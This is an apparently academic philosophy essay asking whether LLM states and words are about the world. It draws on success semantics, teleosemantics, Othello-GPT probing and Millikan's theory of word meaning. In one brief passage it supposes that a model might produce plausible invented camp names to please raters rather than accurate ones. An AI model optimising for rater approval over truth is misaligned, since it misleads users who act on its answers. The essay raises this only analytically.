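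The principle has to hold for *any* desire that might combine with the belief. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of believing that a nearby shop is a bakery. Someone with this belief who wants bread will walk there with money, while someone who wants a recipe will phone a friend who works there. Bread matters to only one of these actions, but both depend on the shop being a bakery, so that is what the belief is about. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that a belief's content is the condition that stays the same while the goals vary.

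Beliefs also depend on one another. Walking to the bakery will fail if the shopper is wrong about its opening hours or the price of bread. Whyte therefore starts with the whole set of beliefs behind each action and compares the sets, much as one solves simultaneous equations:

- if B₁, B₂ and B₃ are all true, action A₁ succeeds;
- if B₁, B₄ and B₅ are all true, action A₂ succeeds.

The content of B₁ is what the success conditions of all such actions have in common.

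### Whose success?

Ezra Klein's search for a camp on two odd days is a good test, because his success depended on facts he didn't know when he asked. As Stone and Stojnić read the story, he could match the names on GPT-5's list with real camps, which suggests that the names referred to those camps. He then enrolled his children in one of them, which suggests that the list was right that it met his needs.

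Suppose Klein read that a camp was open on both days and took children of the right age. He wanted somebody to look after his children, so he filled in the form. This could succeed only if the camp existed, was open on those days and accepted his children. If he had wanted to avoid the traffic outside the camp, he would have driven another way on those days, which also would have made sense only if the camp was open. So on Whyte's principle, his belief was about when the camp was open.

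That explains the content of *Klein's* belief. He formed it by reading the list as English, so the words had a meaning for him before he acted on them. A printed directory, which has no beliefs, could have given him the same belief and the same success. A sentence also can't simply mean whatever its reader successfully acts on, because it would then mean something different for each reader who misunderstood it. A parent who misread "half-term camp" as "half-day camp", for example, would act on a different belief.

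We could instead look at the model's own action. GPT-5 produced a list, and whether that succeeded depends on what the list was for. If the aim was to find places for Klein's children, the list succeeds only if the camps are real and open, and the states that produced it could be about camps. If the aim was to write a reply that raters would like, an invented camp with a plausible name might work just as well. Klein's enrolment is consistent with both aims. So something must determine what the model is trying to do before we can use its success to work out what its states are about.

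Whyte has the same difficulty with people. He explains what a belief is about by the desires it helps to fulfil. But the obvious explanation of what a desire is for relies on beliefs, because it appeals to what the resulting actions would bring about if the person's beliefs were true. To escape this circle, he starts with a few basic desires. Something satisfies a basic desire if it makes the desire go away and makes the person more likely to do the same thing next time. In Shojaeenejad's example, someone hungry at midnight finds a restaurant open all night. The meal ends the hunger, and the person is likely to go back. A disgusting video might also end the hunger, but nobody would learn to watch such videos when hungry.

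Shojaeenejad objects that fake chocolate with the right taste and crunch would satisfy a desire for chocolate in this sense, even though the person wants real chocolate. He prefers to start with desires for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. This helps with an LLM only if it has experiences. Whyte's appeal to reinforcement looks more promising, since developers do reinforce successful behaviour in post-training. But a rater's approval could be like the fake chocolate, because raters approve a convincing list as readily as an accurate one. Companies also usually keep a model's weights fixed after deploying it, so a successful booking doesn't make the model more likely to book the same way for the next customer.

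### Useful falsehoods and lucky successes

Whyte's principle handles useful falsehoods better than James's account of truth does. Dokic and Engel discuss David Papineau's example of people who fight better because they falsely believe that they won't be hurt. *Having* this belief is useful to them, but acting on it by leaving their armour at home fails if an arrow hits them. The belief's content depends on when actions like that would succeed, not on whether having the belief boosts morale.

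Success through luck is harder to account for. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) describes a man who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five but whose watch is an hour fast. He catches the train because the two mistakes cancel out. Whyte answers that a false belief will lead to failure when combined with other desires and true beliefs, and here the man would miss the train if his watch were accurate. Shojaeenejad reports Hattiangadi's reply that this answer works only if true beliefs guarantee success, because otherwise they can lead to failure too.

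A chatbot can succeed by the same kind of luck. It might make up the name of a camp that happens to exist, and the enrolment would go through. So a single success is poor evidence of what the model's states are about, even if success semantics is correct. We need to know how the model would behave across many requests, including those in which a guess would go wrong.

### When true beliefs are not enough

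Robert Brandom's *Unsuccessful Semantics* (1994) argues that true beliefs don't guarantee success. Suppose everything Klein believes about the camp is true, but a pipe bursts and floods the building the night before. His plan fails although he has made no mistake. As Brandom puts it, in words Dokic and Engel quote, "ignorance is no less a threat than error". Comparing sets of beliefs doesn't help, because Klein may have no belief about the pipes.

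Whyte replies that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Klein would then have had a false belief after all. Nanay offers him a dilemma:

- If this is a belief that people need in order to act, they may not need it. Klein only has to *lack* the belief that something will stop him, and he may think no more than that the plan has a good chance.
- If it is by definition whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then true beliefs guarantee success only because Whyte has defined them that way.

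Dokic and Engel suggest that the missing beliefs are implicit. When I drink from a flask, my success puts me in a position to know that the cap wasn't stuck, even if I never thought about the cap. González de Prado Salas points out that this account works only when the action succeeds. Whyte needs a false belief to explain why an action fails, and failing to drink doesn't give anyone grounds for believing that there was no obstacle.

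González de Prado Salas thinks Nanay is too quick to call Whyte's principle empty, but he finds a deeper problem with the principle. Suppose I believe that the water in a pot is boiling, and use it to cook pasta. This fails if the pasta is rotten, so success requires pasta that isn't rotten. We can remove that condition by considering another action based on the same belief, such as using the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta doesn't matter there, although salt in the water does. But very low air pressure would spoil both actions, as would someone knocking over the pot. However many actions we compare, they may still share some obstacle, and we would then have to include its absence in the content of a belief that was only about boiling water.

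This seems right as an objection to deriving content from success *alone*, but it is less clear that content has to be so exact. Simon Blackburn gives up the guarantee and asks what explains success when it isn't an accident. He proposes that a name refers to a thing if, when actions based on the name succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. This fits the camp list well. Klein's enrolment went through partly because of facts about one camp, and if he had picked another name, different facts would have mattered. González de Prado Salas objects that the weather and gravity may also be part of the explanation, and that how much an explanation should include depends on who is asking. Comparing names rules out gravity, which is the same for every camp, but he is right that it may not rule out everything else.

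### A smaller theory for simpler states

Nanay returns to cases more like the chicken's. He limits the theory to the states that directly guide an action, and he requires only that getting things right makes success more likely. To pick up an apple, I need to represent where it is, how big it is and how heavy. The apple may still explode when I touch it, but I have a better chance of eating it if I have these things right. Leaving out a refinement that separates an action from its parts, a state has correctness condition C if

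P(success | C) > P(success | not C),

whatever else is going on in the agent's mind.

Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs. People who put on goggles that shift everything to the left miss when they throw a ball at a basket, but learn to hit it after several tries. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. Nanay holds that their beliefs about where the basket is don't change while they relearn, so the states that change to guide the arm can't be beliefs.

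González de Prado Salas replies with the example of a frog that shoots its tongue at a fly. A frog in the northern hemisphere is more likely to succeed if the fly is in that hemisphere too. Because its tongue might swerve, it is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of where it aims than if the fly is anywhere else in the universe. Neither condition is what the frog represents. Choosing the condition that raises the probability *most* would bring back the problem of obstacles, since that condition would combine the fly's exact position with the absence of gusts of wind, falling leaves and so on. Nanay's version therefore limits what a state could be about but doesn't determine which of the remaining possibilities it is about.

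### Can content still explain success?

We normally say that Klein's plan worked because he was right about the camp. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1996 that theories like Ramsey's and Whyte's undermine this explanation by tying content too closely to success. If being right just *means* being in a state that leads to success, the explanation seems as empty as saying that a pill puts people to sleep because it has the power to do so.

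Fisher disagrees in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success*, arguing that descriptions of content do explain success well, but can do so only if a theory links the two. There is good reason to think the explanation isn't empty. The definition implies that Klein's belief leads to success if the camp is open, but whether the camp is open is a separate fact, and the plan would have failed if it had been closed. The content also depends on many possible actions, so we can use it to explain one of them without circularity. The explanation would be empty if all we knew about a model was that it had produced one useful list.

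### Answering and acting

For a system that only answers questions, success semantics gives the grounding claim little support. The customer's success helps explain what *her* belief is about, but she had to understand the answer before she could act on it. The model's only action is to produce text, and text that helps a user often looks just like text that merely pleases a rater. The model's states might still be about camps or subscriptions, but the user's success is not enough to make them so.

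A model that uses tools can act in more ways. Suppose a booking agent has an internal state that appears when a camp's website shows no free places. The agent tries another camp if told to find a place today, joins the waiting list if told that only this camp will do, and replies that the camp is full if the parent asks what is happening. Each of these actions is right only if the camp is full. This is very close to the pattern that Whyte looks for, with instructions in place of desires. Researchers could test for it by changing the instruction while keeping the state the same, and checking whether the model's actions still depend on the same fact.

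One might object that the instructions belong to the parent, and that a missed booking isn't bad for the model in the way that poisonous caterpillars are bad for the chicken. This matters if success has to be good for whoever acts. If an aim only has to control what the system does, it shouldn't matter who supplied it. But a thermostat might then count as having beliefs about the cold. Shojaeenejad answers such cases by arguing that a state has a definite content only if it can combine flexibly with many others, which is why he denies that tree rings and bacteria have such states. A booking agent that can use the same information for many purposes is much more flexible than a thermostat.

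Even then, the content may be more limited than we hoped. Nanay considers a woman who wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. He accepts that the state guiding her hand represents where the man's face is, but not who he is. Similarly, the state guiding a booking agent through a form might represent only that the date goes in the third box. Despite his criticism, González de Prado Salas allows that success conditions could give the content of a belief that a certain action will work. For the booking agent, that might be "submitting this form will reserve a place". We would need the wider pattern of actions to show that it also has a state about the camp.

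Actual success also matters less in this theory than in the grounding claim. The content of the agent's states depends on when its actions *would* succeed, not on how often they have. If a storm closed every camp for the summer, the agent's bookings would all fail, but its states could have the same content as before. A record of success can help create that content only if the states also have a history of surviving because they worked.

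## How training could make internal states about the world

Teleosemantics, unlike success semantics, depends on a history of success, and the example of a frog helps to explain why. The frog snaps its tongue at flies, but sometimes a passing bee makes the same neurons fire, and the frog snaps at the bee. This seems to be a mistake, but if a state is about whatever causes it, then this one is about flies-or-bees, and the frog was right. Millière and Buckner use this example to show that a theory of content has to explain how a state can be wrong.

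Teleosemantics explains the mistake by what happened to the frog's ancestors. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because animals survived when their hearts pumped blood. Likewise, frogs inherited these neurons because there was often a fly to eat when their ancestors' neurons fired. The neurons' function is therefore to detect flies, and they fail at it when they fire in response to a bee.

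But the history doesn't always settle what a state represents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes the frog's task as catching flies or nutritious objects, because catching these is why the habit of snapping persisted. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) summarises Karen Neander's view that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving things. On her view, a toad that snaps at a small, dark, moving bee hasn't misrepresented anything.

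### What a state needs

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this approach to LLMs. They ask how vectors inside a network could be about things in the world without people interpreting them, which they call the vector grounding problem. It is a new version of the symbol grounding problem, and linking the vectors to pictures or to a database doesn't solve it, because we can ask the same question about the pictures and the database. They argue that an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

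- **Information:** the state carries information about that thing.
- **Selection:** the state persists because carrying this information helped the system to succeed.

*Can We Act on What Language Models Say? Usefulness, Reliability and Meaning* holds that LLMs meet the information condition through human text, just as most people have information about enriched uranium only because others have told them.

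Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. But text can still carry information about coconuts in general, such as where they grow. And a customer who writes "end my plan" usually wants to leave, so an internal state that responds to the message carries information about that particular customer.

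The selection condition is harder to meet. A frog's neurons helped its ancestors eat, whereas pretraining only rewards a network for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that predicting tokens can be a means to something else, such as describing the world accurately, which training can also select for.

### Post-training for accuracy

Their main argument is about post-training. They imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. The judges prefer "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" because of a fact about Spain. So if an internal state helps the model give the right answer, training preserves or strengthens that state because it carries information about Spain.

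The same could happen with the streaming service's model. Suppose the model has a state that usually appears when a customer wants to leave, and raters reward the model for closing the right accounts. The state then acquires the function of indicating that the customer wants to leave. If it appears when a customer only wants a pause, it misrepresents what that customer wants. Even a model that often makes things up can have states with content, as long as training selected those states for carrying information about the world.

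Grindrod objects that post-training is a fairly marginal adjustment, and that pretraining is what makes LLMs so impressive. It would be odd, Grindrod argues, if a marginal adjustment determined whether an LLM's internal states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content has little to do with how impressive a system is, since quite simple animals have states with content.

That seems right, but post-training may still give content to only some of the model's states. They accept that their argument applies only where training emphasised accuracy. If raters checked the capitals of Europe but never asked about small towns, the model's states about Madrid might have content while very similar states about a village did not. One could reply that training selects a general way of storing and retrieving facts, but we would need evidence that the model has one. The example also assumes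 that the judges know the truth, whereas real raters can only reward what looks true to them.

Williams agrees that post-training changes what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone had heard. A model trained only to predict text would succeed if it answered "Warsaw", because most people would still write that. A model also trained to tell the truth would fail with the same answer.

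### A model with no history

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that a developer sets a new network's weights at random and, by coincidence, they match those of a fully trained chatbot. The new network would give the same answers as the chatbot, but they hold that its states would be about nothing, because no selection had given them a function. Even a brief period of further training could start to change that.

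Many people will find this hard to accept, since the two networks do the same things despite the difference in content. A company could use the accidental network, and its customers would be just as satisfied, so usefulness is not enough to give a network's states content. Nobody could find out whether the states had content by examining the network alone, either.

On this theory, only success that shaped the weights contributes to the content of the model's states. The streaming service's ten thousand good conversations came after training, so they contribute nothing unless developers use them to train the model further. The grounding claim may therefore be true of success in training but false of most success in use.

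### What pretraining might do alone

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. It is therefore more efficient for a network to keep track of the situation and use that to predict the text that follows than to memorise every description. As a result, training favours states that track the situation, even though it scores only the predicted text.

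They expect this mainly in limited domains such as board games, where strict rules connect the text with the situation. Ordinary text is much messier because writers lie, joke, and change the subject. Whether a network tracks a situation is partly an empirical question, and researchers have developed ways to investigate it.

### Testing for a representation

Millière and Buckner illustrate the tests with grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to choose between "are" and "is". The subject is "keys", so "are" is correct, but a model that relied on the nearest noun would choose "is". The question is whether a model has an internal state that represents the subject as singular or plural.

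1. **Decode the information.** Researchers train a probe, a small program that takes the model's internal vectors as input and classifies the subject as singular or plural. If it does well on new sentences, the vectors carry information about number.
2. **Intervene.** The model might never use this information, so researchers erase or alter it and leave as much else as possible unchanged. If the model then starts to choose the wrong verbs, it was using the information.
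3. **Check the errors.** Suppose the subject is singular but the model chooses a plural verb. If the probe classifies the vector as plural, researchers can shift it towards singular. If the model then chooses the right verb, its original error probably came from misrepresenting the subject.

Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar intervention. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using that representation.

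Without a theory of content, these tests cannot establish what a state represents. To call a state wrong, we need a standard for what it should have indicated, and Millière and Buckner think a history of selection can provide one. The example also concerns only language, and a model can represent whether a noun is singular or plural without representing any actual keys.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that pretraining can produce states about something other than words comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the current colours of the discs to know which moves are legal.

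In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello. Each of its 60 tokens stood for a square where a player could place a disc. The researchers didn't give it the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares were next to each other. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

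Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly 26% for probes of an untrained network. But these probes were nonlinear, so they could do some computing themselves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe may have computed the board state on its own, perhaps from a record of the moves. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, were wrong more than 20% of the time.

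The linear probes did badly because the researchers had trained them to classify discs as black or white, while the network represented whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). When Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on these categories in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the probes classified the squares with up to 99.6% accuracy.

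Nanda and colleagues also changed squares on this internal board. If x is a vector inside the network and d is the direction that the probe associates with "mine" for a certain square, they replaced x with

x′ = x + αd

where α sets the size of the change. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc really had changed hands. Without the edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors by this standard. With it, they contained 0.10. Using a more complicated way of editing, Li and colleagues got similar results even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the network can't simply have been recalling positions from its training.

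*MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks that learned several versions of Othello at once, and linear probes could still decode the board for each version. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) warns that probes can pick up spurious correlations, but also reports support for the hypothesis from a different method and a wider range of models.

Researchers could apply the third test, checking the errors, to the network's rare illegal moves. If the decoded board was wrong whenever the network made an illegal move, and correcting the board also corrected the move, we would have good evidence that the network had misrepresented the board.

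### A collection of rules of thumb

Closer study suggests that the network works out the state of the board using many local rules. This is less orderly than the simple picture that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. One neuron, for example, helps to apply roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule covers only that part of the board and is sometimes wrong, but other rules often correct its mistakes. Millière and Buckner call this a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules that together give reliable predictions.

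Nanda and colleagues had already found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often identified all the legal moves before it had computed the state of the whole board. Perhaps it has shortcuts for positions with few empty squares. But editing a square of its internal board changed its predictions almost as reliably late in the game as earlier, so it still uses that board.

These findings are evidence against the idea that the network has learned the rules of Othello as a programmer would write them, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that its states have content. A frog also relies on crude cues, but its neurons can still have the function of detecting flies. Likewise, a state can represent that C4 belongs to the opponent even if dozens of unreliable rules produced it.

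But the state may not be about anything outside the text. A program generated the 20 million games by choosing random legal moves, so there were no players, discs or physical board. The list of moves determines the position, so we could say the state merely summarises the list. Goldstein and Levinstein, who think the network represents the game, concede that the rules of Othello are a kind of language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't.

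Whether a summer camp has places left is a different kind of fact, because the words in the prompt don't determine it. Othello-GPT shows that training on prediction can produce internal states that track something not mentioned in the training data, but it doesn't show that pretraining can produce states about camps.

### When the model's structure resembles the world's

Some researchers look for larger patterns instead of single states. A map represents a region partly because towns that are close together on the ground are close together on the map. More generally, a model's states correspond structurally to things in the world if we can pair the states with the things so that relations among the states match relations among the things.

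Williams describes several structural correspondences between models' internal states and the world. In one study, the vectors that models produced for colour words were arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. In another, vectors for historical events were ordered by date along one direction. These results are striking, but structural correspondences are easy to find. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would still not represent the asteroids.

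Williams therefore argues that a system has to *exploit* the correspondence. The relations among its internal states must affect what it does, and its success must depend on how well they match the relations in the world. Rats probably meet both requirements. Their "place cells" are neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. In some models of how rats plan a route, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal, which works only if the connections match the layout of the rat's surroundings.

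Some evidence suggests that relations between vectors affect what LLMs do. Merullo and colleagues found a vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The model's success might depend on whether its vectors match the actual capitals or the words people tend to write together. These usually coincide, so Williams proposes studying cases where they may differ, such as Australia, which writers may mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra, the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to fit either the real capitals or the pattern of words, and see which change improves its performance more. Better performance means more probable text for a model trained only on prediction, and truer answers for one trained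 to be accurate.

No experiment that Williams discusses does all of this. Chen and colleagues came closest, by changing how two models encoded the locations of cities. When they pushed the encoded locations away from the true ones, the models became worse at naming the country a city is in. But the models had only been through pretraining, so Williams thinks the researchers should have scored their answers on probability rather than truth. The researchers also didn't test whether a match with patterns of words would explain the results better. It is plausible that LLMs exploit correspondences with the world, but nobody has shown yet that they do.

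### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model doesn't need a camera to represent dogs, or a body to represent cups, because post-training on text can select for accuracy about the world. They also argue that having a camera or a body isn't enough. For example, the robot SayCan uses an LLM to break instructions into steps, but its developers didn't train the LLM on whether the robot's actions succeeded, so the body gave the LLM's states no new function.

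They are also doubtful about CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, because its training rewards only correct matches. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their view of Othello, because if tracking the board helps a network predict moves, tracking dogs should help CLIP match photographs of dogs with the right captions. They could reply that the rules of a game connect moves with the board much more strictly than anything connects captions with dogs. That would be a reason for caution about CLIP, but photographs of dogs seem at least as closely connected with the world as lists of random moves.

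Coelho Mollo and Millière's view is more convincing for robots that learn from their actions. In a later blog post, they discuss newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of actions. If an internal state persists because it helped a robot pick up a cup, then success in the physical world helped to select that state.

### Is this too easy?

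Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, compares LLMs with PID controllers, devices that keep an oven, for example, at the right temperature. Engineers tune a controller until it works, much as developers tune an LLM. If selection for success gives an LLM's states content, why wouldn't it also give content to the controller's states?

Teleosemantics may also imply that an oven controller's internal signal is about the temperature. The signal carries information about the temperature, and engineers keep the settings that make good use of it. If the sensor breaks, the signal can be wrong. Someone who accepts teleosemantics for LLMs can accept this implication, as long as content doesn't require a mind. But then having states with content is a modest achievement that doesn't distinguish LLMs from ovens.

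Kryszak also points out that people judge what counts as success in both cases. This doesn't show that all the meaning comes from them, because people can select for a purpose without interpreting every state that results. For example, people bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, but a sheepdog's perceptions are still about sheep.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider a different objection, that training is not much like natural selection. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each weight w in a direction that should reduce the model's error:

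w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model is doing, and η sets the size of the step. They think the difference doesn't matter, because both processes favour what works and so provide a standard for success and failure. This seems right, especially since many teleosemantic theories already allow individual learning to give states their functions.

The formula does show, though, that the functions states can acquire depend on L. If L measures only how well the model predicts text, states can acquire functions concerning the world only as a means to better prediction. If L also depends on whether an answer was true or an account was closed correctly, training can select for those outcomes directly.

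### Content that doesn't match our concepts

Even if an LLM's states have content, they may not be about the things we expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could produce states that track features of the world for which people have no concept. Othello-GPT is a mild example, because researchers were looking for states that tracked whether a piece was black or white, but the model's states tracked whether it was "mine" or "yours".

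We might label a state in the service model "wants to cancel" when training selected it because it indicated "will complain if the account stays open". Nearly everyone who wants to cancel would complain, so the two descriptions fit almost all the training conversations equally well. Researchers would need unusual cases to tell them apart, such as a customer who wants to leave but is too polite to complain. If no such case affected training, the model's history may not determine which description is right, just as the frog's history may not determine whether its neurons represent flies or small, dark, moving things.

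This also raises a problem about what the model's sentences mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that when states with content help to produce a sentence, the sentence gets its meaning from them, and readers can misinterpret it. On their view, if the model writes "You want to cancel" because of a state about complaints, the sentence might be about complaints, and the customer who reads it as English would misunderstand it. But Stone and Stojnić's example of the person who says "rats" instead of "cats" suggests that the sentence would keep its ordinary English meaning. So even if selection in training explains what the model's states are about, it may not explain what the model's words mean.

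## Human practice, and why useful systems are kept

If "You want to cancel" has its ordinary meaning whatever state in the model produced it, that meaning must come from something other than the state. Some philosophers think it comes from what people do with words. On their view, a chatbot's reply could get its meaning from a practice of asking, answering and acting in which customers, companies and models take part. Usefulness might then matter after all, because people tend to keep practices that work for them.

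### Meaning as use

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out "slab" and the assistant brings one. Anyone who can take part in this work knows what "slab" means there, and we don't need to look for the meaning in either man's mind. Wittgenstein called such mixtures of talk and action language-games. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) applies the idea to LLMs and stresses that a language-game has standards. If the builder calls for a slab and the assistant brings a beam, the assistant has made a mistake, and the builder can send him back.

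Wittgenstein also imagined someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. Nobody can check whether today's sensation is the same as last week's, so whatever seems right to the diarist counts as right. Wittgenstein concluded that "S" has no correct use and therefore isn't a word. "Cancel" is different, because a customer can check next month's bill to see whether the streaming service understood her.

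Grindrod warns against taking the success of LLMs as proof that Wittgenstein was right, even though they learn from the way people use words. For Wittgenstein, use includes what people do besides talking, and written text leaves most of that out. A full transcript of the builders' day would read "slab, slab, beam, block", and a model could learn which word tends to follow which without learning anything about the stones. Ordinary text is much richer because people also describe what they do with slabs, but a model trained on it still gets only descriptions of the work.

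Once a company puts a model to use, the model's work is much closer to the assistant's job than anything in pretraining. When the service's model reads "end my plan", it closes the account, and a wrong action leads to a complaint.

### Why words last

Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, offers an explanation of why such practices continue. As Grindrod presents her account, every word has a lineage, a history of people copying it from one another, and they kept copying it because it benefited both speakers and hearers. Customers write "cancel" because companies respond by closing accounts, and companies do so because customers who write it usually want to leave. If either side stopped, the other would have less reason to continue. Millikan calls what the word does for both sides its stabilising function. Another word would have worked as well, but once people have settled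 on "cancel", both sides gain by keeping it.

A word keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. Millikan thinks indicative sentences have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, and they still have that function when a liar uses them or nobody is listening.

Meaning requires more than a function, because a handshake has a function but isn't about anything. Millikan adds that a sign is about something if it performs its function by corresponding to how things are. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar, and it works because features of the dance vary with the nectar's location. Similarly, "Your subscription ends on 1 March" helps the customer by matching the date in her account, so it is true only if her subscription ends on that date.

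This account doesn't require the speaker to have an intention on each occasion, so Grindrod can apply it to LLMs. On this view, a model's word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why the model produced it. The function of words doesn't help to explain the ant's trail, which has the shape of a sentence only by coincidence. But an LLM has learned from a huge record of people using words for their own purposes. Grindrod argues that training makes the model sensitive to whatever led people to use each word where they did, and that this sensitivity helps to explain why the model writes "cancel" in one place and "pause" in another.

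Grindrod denies that the same is true of a bigram model, a simple program that picks whichever word most often follows the previous one. This contrast is less convincing than the one with the ant. A bigram model writes "York" after "New" because people have often had reasons to mention New York, so the function of those words also helps explain the model's output. But on Millikan's account grammatical constructions have lineages and functions too, and a bigram model stops following a construction after a word or two. Perhaps the bigram model produces meaningful words in meaningless strings, while the LLM produces meaningful sentences.

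Grindrod finds a similar account of names in the work of Gareth Evans. Kripke had said that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as before. Evans replied with the case of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island. He intended to follow existing usage, but the name now refers to the island because people kept using it that way.

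Evans later distinguished two roles in the practice of using a name. *Producers* deal with the thing named and can add to or correct what people say about it. *Consumers* rely on the information already in circulation, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that LLMs are consumers of every name they use. They have certainly absorbed some of the relevant information, since even early models, with no special training for the task, were fairly good at identifying "Barbara" as a person and "the NHS" as an organisation. Evans thought that consumers must intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

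If LLMs are only consumers, the sceptics are partly right, because without producers there would be no practice to join. But consumers can change a practice if they have enough influence. Grindrod's example is an ancient historian who spreads a falsehood about Aristotle, and a chatbot with millions of readers could easily do the same.

### From words to whole systems

Someone who wanted to give usefulness a larger role in meaning could argue that LLMs, like words, may last because people find them useful.

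1. People act on a model's outputs, as when a customer arranges a new plan for 2 March.
2. If these actions mostly turn out well, the company keeps the model. Where they turn out badly, it has the model retrained.
3. Staff and customers build their habits around the model. The company closes its telephone line, and customers learn how to word a request so that the model deals with it quickly.
4. Developers use the resulting conversations, and other text that people have written with a model's help, to train the next model.

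Each new model then learns from a record that earlier models helped shape. Over time, the customers' wording, their expectations and the models' behaviour adapt to one another, much as the habits of speakers and hearers do. If such a history can give a word its meaning, it might also contribute to the meaning of what a model writes.

For this to work, something has to persist *because* it was useful, and it isn't obvious what that is. A company keeps or replaces a model's weights as a whole, so even if the weights are what persists, its decision doesn't favour any particular internal state.

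Developers often replace the model behind a chatbot while the product keeps its name and customers. The new model's states can hardly get their content from a reputation the old model earned. The history of a line of models is a more plausible source of that content, because developers may train a model on data, ratings and outputs from its predecessors. But developers also make many changes unrelated to what users found helpful.

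The practice is the most durable thing, because customers could still write "cancel my subscription" and have their accounts closed if the company changed its model or supplier, or went back to human clerks. It also fits Millikan's account best, because each side keeps it up in response to the other. But this only modestly supports the grounding claim. People used "cancel" this way long before any model was involved, so the model's usefulness at most helps to maintain the word's meaning.

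A stronger case would be a convention that people and models created together. Suppose customers discover that typing the single word "agent" gets them transferred to a member of staff, and they tell their friends. The company notices that customers who type it are often about to leave, so it trains its next model to transfer them at once. Typing "agent" is now a way of making a request, and it became one because the exchange worked for both sides. The grounding claim seems true of this use of the word, but the meaning belongs to the shared practice and would remain if the company replaced the model.

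Models may also develop conventions among themselves, as in a study by Ashery and colleagues that Fenoglio discusses. Fenoglio argues that these patterns count as norms only if people take them up at some stage, for example when they evaluate the models. Millikan's account doesn't seem to require people to be involved. Bees have a system of signs without any people, as long as dancers and watchers keep responding to each other in ways that work. Fenoglio needs a reason to think that meaning also requires standards that someone can appeal to.

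### Languages that hardly anyone uses

If lasting use gives signs their meaning, then signs that aren't used should have none. *Peirce, meaning, and the Semantic Web* (Legg, 2013) argues for something close to this. The Semantic Web was a project to make web pages meaningful to computers by adding labels that programs could reason with. For example, a label on a page about New Zealand's kauri trees would specify that the page was about trees in the botanical sense, not the mathematical one.

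Developers tried one labelling language after another. XML let authors invent their own labels, but a program could not connect the English label "tree" with the French label "arbre" unless somebody supplied a translation. RDF introduced statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, but could not express a negation such as "the capital of France is not London". OWL, which the web's standards body recommended in February 2004, could express negations and complex definitions. The standards body expected people everywhere to contribute definitions, but few did. Legg found that one public library of definitions had received no additions since 2003.

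Legg thinks the developers had the wrong theory of meaning. They assumed, as she thinks Descartes did, that a sign means whatever its producer intends, so they tried to settle every interpretation in advance. She prefers Peirce's theory, in which a sign's meaning lies in how people interpret it and use it to produce further signs. Legg says that if I name a new species of tree but nobody else adopts the name, my act is meaningless, whatever I intended. So for her, the key argument against languages such as OWL having real significance is that few people used them. She contrasts them with blogs, Wikipedia and the labels people add to photographs, where meaning grew out of uses nobody had planned.

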